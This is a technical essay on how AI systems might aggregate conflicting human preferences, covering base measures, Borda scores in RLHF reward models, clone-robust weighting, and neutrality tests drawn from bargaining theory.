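Relative utilitarianism satisfies those axioms. It rescales each individual's utility to run from 0 to 1 and chooses the option with the highest sum. For policies, two linear programs per individual find the worst and best returns, and one more finds the policy with the highest sum. The Borda rule gives the same result under any base measure that spreads each individual's returns evenly between their worst and best.

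*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the rule from weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms, which no voting rule can satisfy in their original form. One of these axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly relax this axiom so that the strength of people's preferences can count, because measuring strength requires comparing the two options with others.

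In the branching example, the sum is r + (1 − r) = 1 for every policy, so all policies tie. If one camp is larger, it gets everything. A minority can win only if its members care more, relative to their own range.

Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by the economist David Pearce in which changing that range reverses the result. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options, every child's utilities become 0 and 1, and x wins by four to one. If the comparison also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one toy is a tiny part of those children's ranges, and y wins. The rule has an axiomatic basis both when it uses only the available options and when it uses all possible options.

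Outcomes that nobody wants improve the decision here, but they can also distort it. Suppose the system in the branching example can also sound a loud alarm. The person who wants Left finds the alarm ten times as bad as Right, while the other finds it as bad as Left. The rescaled utilities of Left, Right and the alarm are 1, 0.9 and 0 for the first person, and 0, 1 and 0 for the second. Right has a total of 1.9 against 1 for Left, so the system always goes Right. The first person loses all influence over the choice between Left and Right because the system could also sound an alarm that is much worse for them. Nash bargaining gives the same result if the fallback is each person's worst return.

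Duplicates have no such effect, because they leave the best and worst options unchanged. Peitler and Schlag extend this to any option that each individual regards as equal to some mixture of the others. They warn that a planner who can freely choose the reference set can justify nearly any decision. Their broader version uses all possible options in a given setting, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are possible.

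### Trading one choice for another

| Rule | Right-probability, one person on each side | Right-probability, 10% want Right | What somebody still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | Tie | 0 | What people compare |
| Random dictatorship | 0.5 | 0.1 | How to break ties between favourites |
| Nash bargaining over worst returns | 0.5 | 0.1 | The fallback |
| Relative utilitarianism | Tie | 0 | The options that set the range |

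Each rule replaces the base measure with another choice, but usually a simpler one. A fallback requires one number per individual and a range requires two, whereas a base measure assigns weight to every region of a space that may have over a thousand dimensions. People can argue sensibly about what happens if they fail to agree, or whether the alarm belongs on the list. However, one extreme option can drastically change a rescaled utility, while it usually takes many extra options to change a volume much.

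In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and propose giving up preference aggregation. They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This would remove the need for ranks, but negotiation also has a fallback outcome if the parties fail to agree, and negotiating favours people who can more easily wait.

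### Using several measures at once

An intermediate proposal keeps ranks but computes them with a set of measures, and accepts only the judgements on which all of them agree. The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) takes a similar approach to statistical inference. Suppose we draw marbles from a bag without knowing which colours it contains. Walley uses every Dirichlet distribution with a fixed total weight s as a starting belief. After N draws, n of them red, the probability that the next marble is red lies between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s). With s = 2 and three red marbles in ten draws, this is 0.25 to 0.42. The range stays the same whether we list blue and green separately or together as "not red".

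Walley's range runs from 0 to 1 before the first draw, and only data can narrow it. No data arrive to correct a base measure, so admitting every measure would permit every compromise between two opposed people, and the set of measures therefore has to be limited to a shortlist.

Suppose the shortlist contains the volume measure and the per-state uniform measure, and k = 10. We reject a policy if another policy has a higher lowest rank under both measures. The lowest rank peaks at r = 0.933 by volume and at r = 0.5 under the per-state uniform measure. Going Right more often raises the lowest rank under both measures when r is below 0.5, and lowers it under both when r is above 0.933. Between these values, it raises the lowest rank by volume but lowers it under the per-state uniform measure, so we keep every policy with r from 0.5 to 0.933.

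A stricter rule requires a policy to be acceptable under each measure separately, but no policy may pass. For example, if 10% of people want Right, the proportional veto core is close to r = 0.79 by volume and r = 0.1 under the per-state uniform measure, so no policy is in both cores. A more cautious rule chooses the policy that maximizes the lowest rank either person gives it under either measure. This rule selects r ≈ 0.835, where r^10 = 1 − r, and each person's rank is then at least about 0.165 under both measures.

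The person who wants Left can object that both measures put the compromise at an even split or further towards Right. They might ask to add a measure under which Left has ten versions and Right has one, which would widen the range to 0.067–0.933. A shortlist is easier to agree on than a single measure, because adding someone else's measure doesn't remove your own. But each addition can make the result less definite.

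A range is most useful when it is so narrow that the remaining differences don't matter. In the delivery van example, the policies chosen under the same two measures leave the van out between 25% and 33% of the time, and the resident and the neighbour might accept anything in between. A wide range can still rule out proposals that no admitted measure supports, such as going Right 20% of the time when the range is 50% to 93.3%. It also shows the designer that the result depends heavily on the measure, and it gives the group limits for bargaining or voting. But if the system has to act before the group decides, the policy it follows in the meantime becomes the compromise.

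## What counts as one policy: duplicates and the evidence from preference training

Suppose a system can choose among ten shades for a lamp, and nobody cares which it picks. Under volume on the occupancy polytope, these count as ten options, and many of the objections to that measure start from the belief that they should count as one. Voting theorists have a precise criterion for handling such duplicates, and developers of language models face the same question when they train on human comparisons.

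### Independence of clones

In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed that an election's result should not depend on how many similar candidates stand. As Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), a group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of them. Voters may still prefer some clones to others. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone, while at least one other remains, never changes whether a given outsider wins or whether the winner comes from the group.

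The Borda rule fails this test. Suppose three people prefer *a* to *b*, and two prefer *b* to *a*. Each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so *a* wins by 3 to 2. If we add an option that everyone ranks just below *b*, then *b* wins by 7 to 6, because its two supporters now place it two places above *a*, while the other three people still place *a* only one place above *b*. Ranks work the same way, except that the distance between two options is the measure of everything ranked between them.

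### One action in several versions

In an example with a single state, one individual wants action *a*, another wants *b*, and nobody wants *c*. The modeler lists *a* as k identical versions. If a policy chooses some version of *a* with probability x and chooses *b* with probability y, then under the volume measure the person who wants *a* gives it the rank (k + 1)x^k − k·x^(k+1), and the person who wants *b* gives it the rank 1 − (1 − y)^(k+1).

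Both ranks rise with the probability of the wanted action, so the Borda rule never plays *c*, and y = 1 − x. The sum of ranks is then 1 + (k + 1)x^k(1 − x), which is highest at x = k/(k + 1).

| Versions of *a* (k) | Probability of *a*, Borda rule | Rank for the person who wants *a* | Rank for the person who wants *b* | Probability of *a*, max-quantile rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
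| 2 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

With nine versions of *a*, the second person gets *b* only a tenth of the time. The max-quantile rule is almost as sensitive to duplicates. With a single state, the per-state uniform measure gives the same figures.

The system never plays *c*, but the Borda result depends on *c* being available. Without it, the two people would have exactly opposite preferences, and every policy would tie.

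### Weights that add up

One repair uses Dirichlet distributions with unequal weights. The total probability of several actions then has the same distribution as the probability of a single action with their combined weight. Suppose *b* and *c* each have a weight of 1, and the k versions of *a* share a weight of 1 between them. The probability of *a* under the Borda rule is then 1/2 for every k. The same method restores the even split in the branching example if the versions of Right together have the same weight as Left.

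The method also works for a dimmer switch with a continuum of settings, where statisticians call the resulting distribution a Dirichlet process. We then have to choose how much weight to give each part of the dimmer's range, and a weighting that is uniform in voltage may not be uniform in brightness.

The drawback of this repair is that the measure no longer treats all listed actions alike, since each version of *a* has a weight of 1/k and *b* has a weight of 1. Somebody first has to sort the actions into real options and decide how much weight each option gets. If *a* has weight A, *b* has weight B and *c* has weight 1, the Borda rule gives *a* a probability of A/(A + B), so in this example the rule just returns the ratio that somebody entered. The weight of *c* can matter too. If A = 2 and B = 1, doubling the weight of *c* lowers the probability of *a* from 0.67 to 0.63.

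Giving each real option equal weight is an obvious choice, but it requires a list of those options. We could treat two actions as one whenever everybody is indifferent between them, but this makes the result depend on tiny differences in preference. If the person who wants *a* begins to rank its nine versions by tiny margins, the versions count as nine separate options, and the probability of *a* rises from 0.5 to about 0.9.

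### Moral theories as voters

Philosophers have debated the same repair in work on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is right. In *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016), William MacAskill treats moral theories as voters, weights each by how likely the agent thinks it is to be true, and combines their rankings with the Borda rule. The result depends on how finely the agent divides up the options, for example on whether giving to charity with the left hand and with the right hand count as one option or two.

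MacAskill's solution is a measure over options. An option's score under a theory is the total measure of the options that the theory ranks lower, minus the total measure of those it ranks higher. If there are no ties, this is one less than twice the option's rank. Splitting an option splits its measure, so the scores of the other options do not change.

Christian Tarsney replies in *Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice* (2019) that there may be no natural way to define the measure without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. Tarsney also objects that the Borda rule turns mere orderings into quantities, and recommends a rule based on pairwise comparisons instead.

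Volume on the polytope is a candidate for the natural measure in policy aggregation, because it has a mathematical justification that measures over everyday actions lack. But Tarsney's worry about irrelevant facts still applies, because volume depends on how many actions the modeler lists, even if no one cares about the differences between them.

### Reward models as Borda scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually fit the reward model by the Bradley–Terry method, which assumes that answer *a* beats answer *b* with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where u(a) and u(b) are the answers' scores. The method does not model disagreement between annotators, so it combines their conflicting judgements into one set of scores.

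Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores order the answers by Borda count, which here is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. They also show that this count is the share of answers that an annotator likes no better than the one being scored, averaged over annotators. Apart from the treatment of ties, this is the average of the ranks F_i, with the sampled answers as the base measure.

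Halpern and colleagues prove that, for any sampling distribution, answers with higher win rates against the sampled answers get higher fitted scores. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, and at the best fit the predicted rate must equal the actual rate, because otherwise a small change in the score would improve the fit.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models are more constrained. Halpern and colleagues report that a constrained model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The Borda rule therefore describes the target of training, which a real model may not reach.

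In a simple test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the answers are the numbers from 0 to 1. An answer a below 0.8 has utility a for everyone. An answer a of 0.8 or more has utility 2a for half of the annotators and 0 for the other half, so its average utility is also a. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility. Under the Borda count, an answer just below 0.8 wins 90% of its comparisons, while the answer 1 wins 55%.

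Those figures depend on which answers the annotators see. In the test, only a fifth of the answers come from the divisive range above 0.8. If more than two thirds came from that range, the answer 1 would have a higher win rate than any answer below 0.8, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on real data, in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, the model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The model trained on both evidently blends the two standards into a single score, but we can't tell from these percentages whether it blends them by Borda count.

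Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, make the sampling distribution explicit. They call it μ and choose the policy π that maximizes

E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − τ · KL(π, π_ref),

where y is an answer from π and y′ an answer from μ. Ψ is a function that never decreases, π_ref is a reference model, KL measures how far π has moved from it, and τ sets the penalty for moving.

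If Ψ leaves probabilities unchanged, each answer's reward is its win rate against μ, which is a Borda score with μ as the base measure. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recommend this version because standard methods can push the reward towards infinity when one answer always beats another, and the penalty then stops working.

They also show that μ makes no difference when Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and one set of Bradley–Terry scores explains all the comparisons, because μ then only adds a constant to the rewards. If such scores exist but Ψ is the identity, μ changes the size of the rewards but not their order. The order can depend on μ only when no single set of scores can capture how people disagree.

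The reference model also affects the outcome. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, half of the annotators prefer the first kind, the other half prefer the second, and all of them are indifferent between answers of the same kind. Every answer then has a win rate of 1/2, whatever μ is, so training leaves the reference model unchanged. If the reference model produced the first kind of answer 90% of the time, the trained model does too.

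The base measure μ often depends on what an earlier version of the model tends to write, and developers rarely choose it for its fairness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays Dai and Fleisig's point that a model's possible outputs form a vast structured space, unlike the separate candidates in an election, and the model changes as developers collect data. If developers sample each new batch of answers from the latest model, μ changes during training.

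### Near-copies in preference data

Language models seldom repeat an answer word for word, but they often reword it. Procaccia and colleagues therefore extend Tideman's idea to near-copies. They represent each answer as a point in space, for example with an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text). They assume that each annotator's rewards are similar for answers that are close together in this space.

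A method is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close to an existing one hardly changes any of the learned rewards. More precisely, for every set of answers and every tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ. The new answer's reward must also be within δ of its neighbour's. The requirement applies only when the win rates in the data match those in the population, because otherwise a near-copy can provide new information. It is stricter than Tideman's criterion in one respect, since it requires all the rewards to stay stable, not just the winner.

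The standard method fails even with an exact copy. In the counterexample that Procaccia and colleagues use, 40% of annotators prefer *a* to *b* to *c*, 30% prefer *c* to *a* to *b*, and 30% prefer *b* to *c* to *a*. They choose with some noise, which leads to these chances of winning a comparison:

| Answer | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Total | Total with a copy of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
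| *a* | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| *b* | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| *c* | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Adding a copy of *c* changes the winner from *a* to *b*, because *b* usually beats *c* and *a* usually loses to it. So a duplicate can change which of two other answers wins without coming close to winning itself.

Developers can merge exact copies before training. To merge near-copies, they would need a similarity cut-off, and the rewards could jump when two answers crossed it. Maximal lotteries do not avoid this problem. They ignore exact copies, but according to Halpern and colleagues, adding a near-copy can change them, however close it is to the original.

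The solution that Procaccia and colleagues propose is to give each answer a weight equal to the share of the whole space S of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In the training objective, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. The learned scores then order the answers by weighted win rate,

Σ w(y) · P(x beats y), summed over all answers y in the data.

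A near-copy takes almost all of its weight from its neighbour, and people's preferences between it and other answers are nearly the same as their preferences between the neighbour and those answers, so adding it hardly changes the training objective. Because the objective curves upwards in every direction, its minimum can't move far either. The proof bounds the change in any reward by a constant times the square root of ε.

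Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the request "Describe Paris". The model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played the annotators, who were of three types:

| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | Really likes | Mildly interested | Very uninterested |
| Art | Mildly interested | Very uninterested | Really likes |
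| Food | Very uninterested | Really likes | Mildly interested |

They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they drew the topics of each pair at random from food, art and romance. The second added a fourth topic, restaurants, as a near-copy of food. They then trained small neural networks to predict rewards from the embeddings, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted method, the average rewards for the three topics were roughly the same in both datasets.

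The Borda rule predicts the switch. If annotators always follow their stated tastes and regard restaurants as food, the win rates in the first dataset are 0.53 for romance, 0.50 for art and 0.47 for food. In the second, art rises to 0.55 and romance falls to 0.50. If romance and art are equally common, art overtakes romance when food makes up more than 40% of the answers.

This is good evidence that the problem can occur in a trained reward model, but not that it is common. The researchers built the imbalance into the data, and they point out that ordinary answers to the same request may cover several topics. The theorem also assumes many comparisons for every pair of answers, while each answer in the experiment appears in only one comparison. The weighted method still worked, which suggests that the networks generalized between similar answers.

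### Closeness is also a choice

The weighted method replaces the distribution of sampled answers with volume in the space of embeddings. Procaccia and colleagues describe it as an approximation to standard training on every possible answer in S, with all answers weighted equally. It therefore changes the base measure, and the new measure needs its own justification.

Stability alone is not enough. Suppose answers about food fill more than 40% of S, and romance and art share the rest equally. The weighted method would then favour art in both datasets, but this stable result would depend on how much room the embedding gives to food. An embedding could give food more room by separating bistros from bakeries more finely than it separates painters from sculptors.

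The argument for volume on the occupancy polytope relies on returns being linear in occupancy. There is no reason to expect an annotator's reward to be linear in an embedding, so no comparable argument singles out one embedding or its uniform measure.

The boundaries of S are also a choice. In their main test, Procaccia and colleagues used a unit cube in a space of up to 1,500 dimensions, and they acknowledge that much of it may not correspond to any reasonable answer. They also tried a region closer to the observed answers, and romance again had the highest reward in both datasets. This is reassuring, but both tests used the same embedding. The individual weights are probably rough, because they estimated them from 100,000 random points, an average of about 50 for each of some 2,000 answers.

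Two answers can also be close in an embedding but far apart in people's preferences. Adding "not" to an answer may barely move it in the embedding but reverse annotators' opinion of it. The two answers would then share a weight as near-copies, even though people disagree sharply about which is better. The assumption that rewards change gradually is meant to exclude such cases, but whether it holds depends on the embedding.

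Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, are mainly interested in benchmarks that combine many tests of AI systems, where near-identical tests can count twice. They object that the weights of Procaccia and colleagues can be very different for two neighbouring items. This happens in an example that Procaccia and colleagues use to explain their method. Three answers lie at three corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy is added a tenth of a side away along the top edge, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395.

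Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that some unfairness of this kind is unavoidable if a cluster of near-copies must always keep the weight of a single item. If one item is far from a tight cluster of three, the cluster gets half of the weight. When two of its members are much closer to each other than to the third, those two must split the weight that the third gets alone, so the weights are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. When the three form an equilateral triangle, symmetry requires 1/6 each. Shrinking the cluster makes the two arrangements as similar as we like, but their weights stay different.

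They therefore relax the requirement so that a near-copy may change the weights of nearby items but not of distant ones. Their method counts each point within a distance r of at least one item once, and splits that count equally among all the items within that distance. Two near-copies and one distant item then get weights of about 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

Unfair weighting between neighbours does little harm to Borda scores. If people regard two answers as nearly the same, every other answer does about equally well against both, so only their combined weight matters. In a benchmark, however, the designers of a test may care about that test's individual weight.

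Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method requires a radius r, though not a boundary for the space. If r is very small, no items share votes, and all of them have equal weight. The weights are also almost equal if r is very large, because every item then shares nearly all its votes with all the others. The method discounts duplicates only for values of r in between, so whoever sets r decides whether restaurants count as a version of food. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also let the user choose how to measure distance. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about the method of Procaccia and colleagues, which doesn't require developers to search for duplicates but does require them to specify when two answers are close.

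Volume on the occupancy polytope does not depend on which policies are sampled, so near-copies in a sample do not affect it. New versions of an action do affect it, because they add dimensions to the polytope. Weighting each sampled policy by the volume around it cannot remove this effect, because the weighting only approximates the volume measure.

To count ten shades as one, the measure has to ignore differences that nobody cares about. Volume in the space of people's returns does this, but it treats a tiny preference like a large one. Suppose *a* comes in two versions, one person wants *a*, and another wants *b*. An even split between *a* and *b* has a rank of 0.75 for the person who wants *a*. Then a second supporter of *b* joins, who differs from the first only in slightly preferring one version of *a* to the other. This adds a dimension to the space of returns, and the rank of the even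 split falls to 0.5, however slight the new preference is.

A distance between lists of returns would let a designer ignore such a small difference. But a distance requires a unit for each person's returns, and using ranks was supposed to make those units unnecessary.

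## Which measures are neutral between individuals

Voting theorists call a rule neutral if no option does better or worse because of its name. A measure can meet this standard for policies and still treat people unequally. Suppose a lamp can be off, or on in any of ten shades. One person wants it off, another wants it on, and neither cares about the shade. This is the branching example with ten versions of Right. The volume measure treats the eleven settings alike, so swapping their names changes nothing. But under this measure, the max-quantile rule keeps the lamp on 93% of the time, which favors the person who wants it on.

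The two people's positions are symmetric in everything they care about, since each gets what they want exactly when the other doesn't. The only difference is that the description contains ten ways to please one and one way to please the other. A measure is neutral between individuals if it does not favour anyone's interests because of features like this. There are several ways to make this idea precise, and each suits a different measure.

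### Six tests

Multiplying someone's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, should not change the result. Summing rewards fails this test. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates the test with a negotiation in which the European Union and a candidate country set a tariff t between 0 and 1, with payoffs of 1 − t for the Union and t for the candidate. If we double the Union's payoffs, the Nash rule keeps t at 1/2, but a rule that equalizes the two payoffs changes t from 1/2 to 2/3. The best objection to this test is that differences in the size of people's rewards are sometimes real. For example, a measure that ignores the difference between one person losing a limb and another losing an afternoon is hardly neutral.

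Swapping two people's rewards should swap their returns. Kıbrıs calls this anonymity, and every measure the designer fixes in advance satisfies it. If the two people with the lamp exchange wishes, they also exchange outcomes, so the volume measure favours a kind of wish, not a particular person. Symmetry is stricter and requires equal returns whenever the set of achievable returns is unchanged by people changing places. The lamp can give the two people any pair of returns (1 − r, r) with r between 0 and 1. That set is symmetric, but the volume measure leads to returns of 0.07 and 0.93.

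The objection to symmetry is that it depends only on returns. Bargaining theorists treat two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same achievable payoffs and the same fallback, even if they differ physically. Kıbrıs notes that critics have attacked this assumption, known as welfarism. Anyone who thinks the number of shades matters in itself must also reject welfarism.

Adding duplicates of an option should not change the result. Otherwise, as Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, a central planner could influence the result by introducing variants of an option. But the number of similar options can be informative. Chooi and colleagues want 99 neutral summaries to outweigh one insult, and a rule that counts the summaries as one option cannot ensure this.

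The result also should not depend on whether the modeler splits a decision into steps. Choosing between *a*, *b* and *c* is equivalent to choosing between *a* and "something else", and then between *b* and *c* if "something else" was chosen. Suppose one person wants *a* and another is equally happy with *b* or *c*. Under the per-state uniform measure, the max-quantile rule plays *a* 29% of the time with one decision and 50% with two steps. The best defense of this difference is that modelers tend to group options that people regard as similar, so the steps are a rough guide to what counts as one option.

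With a high guaranteed rank, a designer can promise every person something before learning what the others want. But equal ranks can give people very unequal amounts of utility. In an example from Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, all but one of n people want the model at one end of a line, and the last person wants the model at the other end. With 100 people, the model in the middle has a rank of 1/2 for everyone. If it is chosen, each of the 99 loses about half of their best possible utility. The last person gains only 0.5% of theirs, because their utility rises steeply only near their own end.

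Finally, a third person's wishes should affect the result without changing how the first two people's wishes count. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by Stuart Armstrong about combining moral theories or the aims of different agents, calls a method of scaling utilities "individual" if each person's scale doesn't depend on who else is present, and "collective" otherwise. Nash bargaining is collective, and so is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain without pushing anybody below the fallback. Supporters of collective methods can reply that what a person may reasonably expect depends on whom they have to share with.

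### How the measures do

The table applies these tests to the measures from earlier sections and to return-space volume, the uniform measure on the set of achievable lists of returns, with one return for each person. We used this measure earlier to ignore differences that nobody cares about. "Favourites" means a measure that gives equal weight to each person's favourite policy. The swapping column uses the strict version of the test, and the last column shows whether the first two people's ranks stay the same when a third person joins.

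| Base measure | Rescaling | Swapping | Duplicates | Steps | Guaranteed rank | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Yes | No | No | Yes | At least 1/e | Yes |
| Per-state uniform | Yes | No | Only in a later step | No | Can approach 0 | Yes |
| Counting complete rules | Yes | No | Only in a later step | No | Can approach 0 | Yes |
| Counting distinct behaviours | Yes | No | No | Yes | Can approach 0 | Yes |
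| Jeffreys, unweighted | Yes | No | Only in a later step | No | Can approach 0 | Yes |
| Jeffreys, weighted by visits | Yes | No | No | Yes | Can be below 1/e | Yes |
| Favourites | Yes | Depends on ties | Yes | Yes | Can approach 0 | No |
| Return-space volume | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 1/e | No |

All of these measures pass the rescaling test, because they don't use any information about a person that depends on the units. The utility-weighted measure that Chooi and colleagues propose would fail it, as the example of Ann and Ben showed.

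The columns for duplicates and steps show that the per-state uniform measure is less neutral than it seemed. It gave an even split in the branching example for any number of versions only because the modeler put the choice of version in a second step. If the system chooses between "off" and the ten shades in a single decision, the per-state uniform measure is the same as volume, and the lamp is on 93% of the time. The unweighted Jeffreys measure and the count of complete rules also ignore the shades only because the shade is chosen in a second step.

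Return-space volume passes every test except the last. As an earlier section showed, rescaling one person's rewards does not change the ranks under this measure. In the lamp example, the achievable returns form a line segment, so the max-quantile rule selects r = 0.5 for any number of shades.

Its guarantee is also slightly better than ordinary volume's when there are few people, because the set then has few dimensions. With three people, some policy has a rank of at least (3/4)³, or about 0.42, for all of them.

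### A precedent in bargaining theory

Economists have used areas in the space of returns for decades. In *The area monotonic solution to the cooperative bargaining problem*, Anbarci and Bigelow (1994) plot the utilities two people can achieve and draw a line from the fallback to divide this set into two equal areas. Their solution is the point where the line meets the Pareto frontier.

Kıbrıs describes the same solution differently, as the Pareto-optimal point for which the area of outcomes better than that point for the first person equals the area of outcomes better for the second. The two descriptions agree because the line from the fallback to the chosen point is the diagonal of a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, so it cuts the rectangle in half. Bargaining theorists assume that people can always throw utility away, so every point in the rectangle is achievable. The achievable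 outcomes outside the rectangle are better for one person on one side of the line and better for the other person on the other side. The line therefore halves the whole set exactly when these two regions have equal areas.

For two people, this rule is almost the max-quantile rule under return-space volume. A person's rank is 1 minus the share of the set that they prefer to the chosen outcome, so two people have equal ranks when the areas they each prefer are equal. The rules differ only because a system cannot always throw utility away, and return-space volume counts only what some policy can achieve.

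Anbarci and Bigelow's solution is the only one that satisfies symmetry, a weak form of Pareto optimality, independence of the units of utility, and their own condition, area monotonicity. Area monotonicity replaces Nash's axiom that if some of the available outcomes disappear but the agreed one remains, the agreement should stand. In *Dynamics and axiomatics of the equal area bargaining solution*, Calvo Ramón and Peters (2000) derive the same solution from a process they interpret as equal concessions.

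These results strengthen the case for return-space volume, but they don't make it the only fair choice. Suppose the candidate country's payoff from the tariff is √t instead of t, while the Union's is still 1 − t. The Nash rule then sets the tariff at 0.33, the equal-area rule at 0.36 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at 0.38. All three rules treat the parties symmetrically and don't depend on the units of payoff. The same set can also be measured in other ways. *Bargaining Solutions via Surface Measures* (Rosenmüller, 2021) constructs measures on the Pareto frontier alone, for any number of people, so interior outcomes have no weight.

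Return-space volume ignores duplicate options but not bad ones, even if nobody wants them. Suppose that, as in an earlier example, the system could also sound an alarm, which one person finds as bad as Left and the other finds ten times as bad as Right. With one version of Right, the achievable returns form a triangle with corners (1, 0) for Left, (0.9, 1) for Right and (0, 0) for the alarm. The max-quantile rule never sounds the alarm, but adding that option makes it go Right 76% of the time instead of 50%. The alarm distorts relative utilitarianism more in this example, making it go Right all the time.

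### When a third person joins

Suppose Right has at least two versions, and a third person joins who wants one particular version. If that version has probability q, the three people's returns are 1 − r, r and q. Since q can be anything from 0 to r, the achievable lists of returns form a triangle. Most of its area lies at high values of r, where q has a wider range. A policy with Right-probability r has rank r² for the person who wants Right and 1 − r² for the person who wants Left. The max-quantile rule therefore selects r = 0.707 instead of 0.5.

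The change comes entirely from the third person's preference between versions, about which the person who wants Left has no opinion. If the third person were happy with any version, the returns would still form a line segment and r would stay at 0.5, even though two people would want Right and only one would want Left. The third person also doesn't cause the change by needing more of Right. If the system goes Right half of the time and always uses their version, their rank is already 0.75, well above the 0.25 of the person who wants Right.

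With ten versions and nine newcomers who each want a different one, r reaches 0.933, the same value as under ordinary volume. The values match because people's preferences are now varied enough for their returns to determine every frequency. When that happens, the set of returns is an affine copy of the occupancy polytope, so the two measures give the same ranks. Ordinary volume therefore treats any group as if it contained people who cared about every difference the modeler listed.

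The value of r can change even without a newcomer. If the person who wants Right claims a very slight preference for one version, the pairs of returns form a thin triangle instead of a segment, and the selected policy again goes Right about 71% of the time. So although the rule was meant to ignore the versions, this person gains by pretending to prefer one. The person who wants Left cannot do this, because Left has only one version.

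Return-space volume can also make a merged group reject a policy that each of the original groups accepts. Suppose one pair of people disagree about whether to go Left or Right, and another pair disagree about whether to use one version of Right. On its own, the first pair chooses any policy that goes Right half of the time, and the second pair chooses any policy that uses that version half of the time. Both pairs therefore accept a policy that goes Left half of the time and uses that version the other half. If the pairs merge, however, this policy has a rank of only 1/4 for two of the four people. The merged group instead goes Right 71% of the time and uses the disputed version 29% of the time, which gives everyone a rank of 1/2.

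Brandl and colleagues call the property that fails here population-consistency, which requires that any option two groups would each choose separately is also chosen when they vote together. They want it partly to stop a planner from influencing results by dividing up the electorate. With a fixed base measure, the max-quantile rule always has this property, because a policy with the highest possible lowest rank in each of two groups also has the highest possible lowest rank in the combined group. The Borda rule has it too, because the combined group's rank sums are the two groups' sums added together. A planner can therefore exploit return-space volume by deciding who votes together, although ordinary volume can also be exploited, by adding versions of an option.

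### Should a wish that is easy to meet count for more?

Defenders of ordinary volume can deny that the lamp example shows bias. Ten of the eleven settings please the person who wants the lamp on, so a randomly chosen setting would please them 91% of the time and the other person 9% of the time. An even split gives the first person far less than a random choice would, and the second far more. On this view, a person whose wish can be met in many ways starts from a higher baseline, and a fair rule should reflect that.

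This argument needs the moral premise that people have a claim to what a random policy would give them. Armstrong offers some support for such a baseline. Someone with a single aim has to move from a random outcome to the best one, so the distance between the two is a natural unit for comparing utilities. With equal weight on the eleven settings, that distance is 1/11 of the full range for the person who wants the lamp on and 10/11 for the other person. Rescaling their utilities to make the two distances equal gives the first person's wishes ten times as much weight, so the lamp is always on.

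But an equally symmetric method has the opposite effect. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who suggested giving each person's worst option a utility of 0 and scaling the rest so that all their utilities add up to 1. Sen used this method to show that scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 is not the only symmetric approach. The person who wants the lamp on now has to spread one unit of utility over ten settings, while the other person gives a whole unit to "off", so the lamp is always off. Having many acceptable options can therefore count against a person. The method assumes that somebody who is happy with ten settings has little at stake in any one of them.

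*Statistical normalization methods*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, tentatively recommends giving everyone's utilities the same variance across the options, as the best account of "equal say". When two people want exactly opposite things, their utilities always have the same variance relative to their ranges, so neither gets extra weight, whatever the number of settings. Armstrong shows, however, that duplicates can change the method's weights in other cases. Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors also prefer to set the scale over all the decisions that might arise, not separately in each one. That would help if people were equally likely to have many acceptable options or few, but it would not help somebody who always wants something specific.

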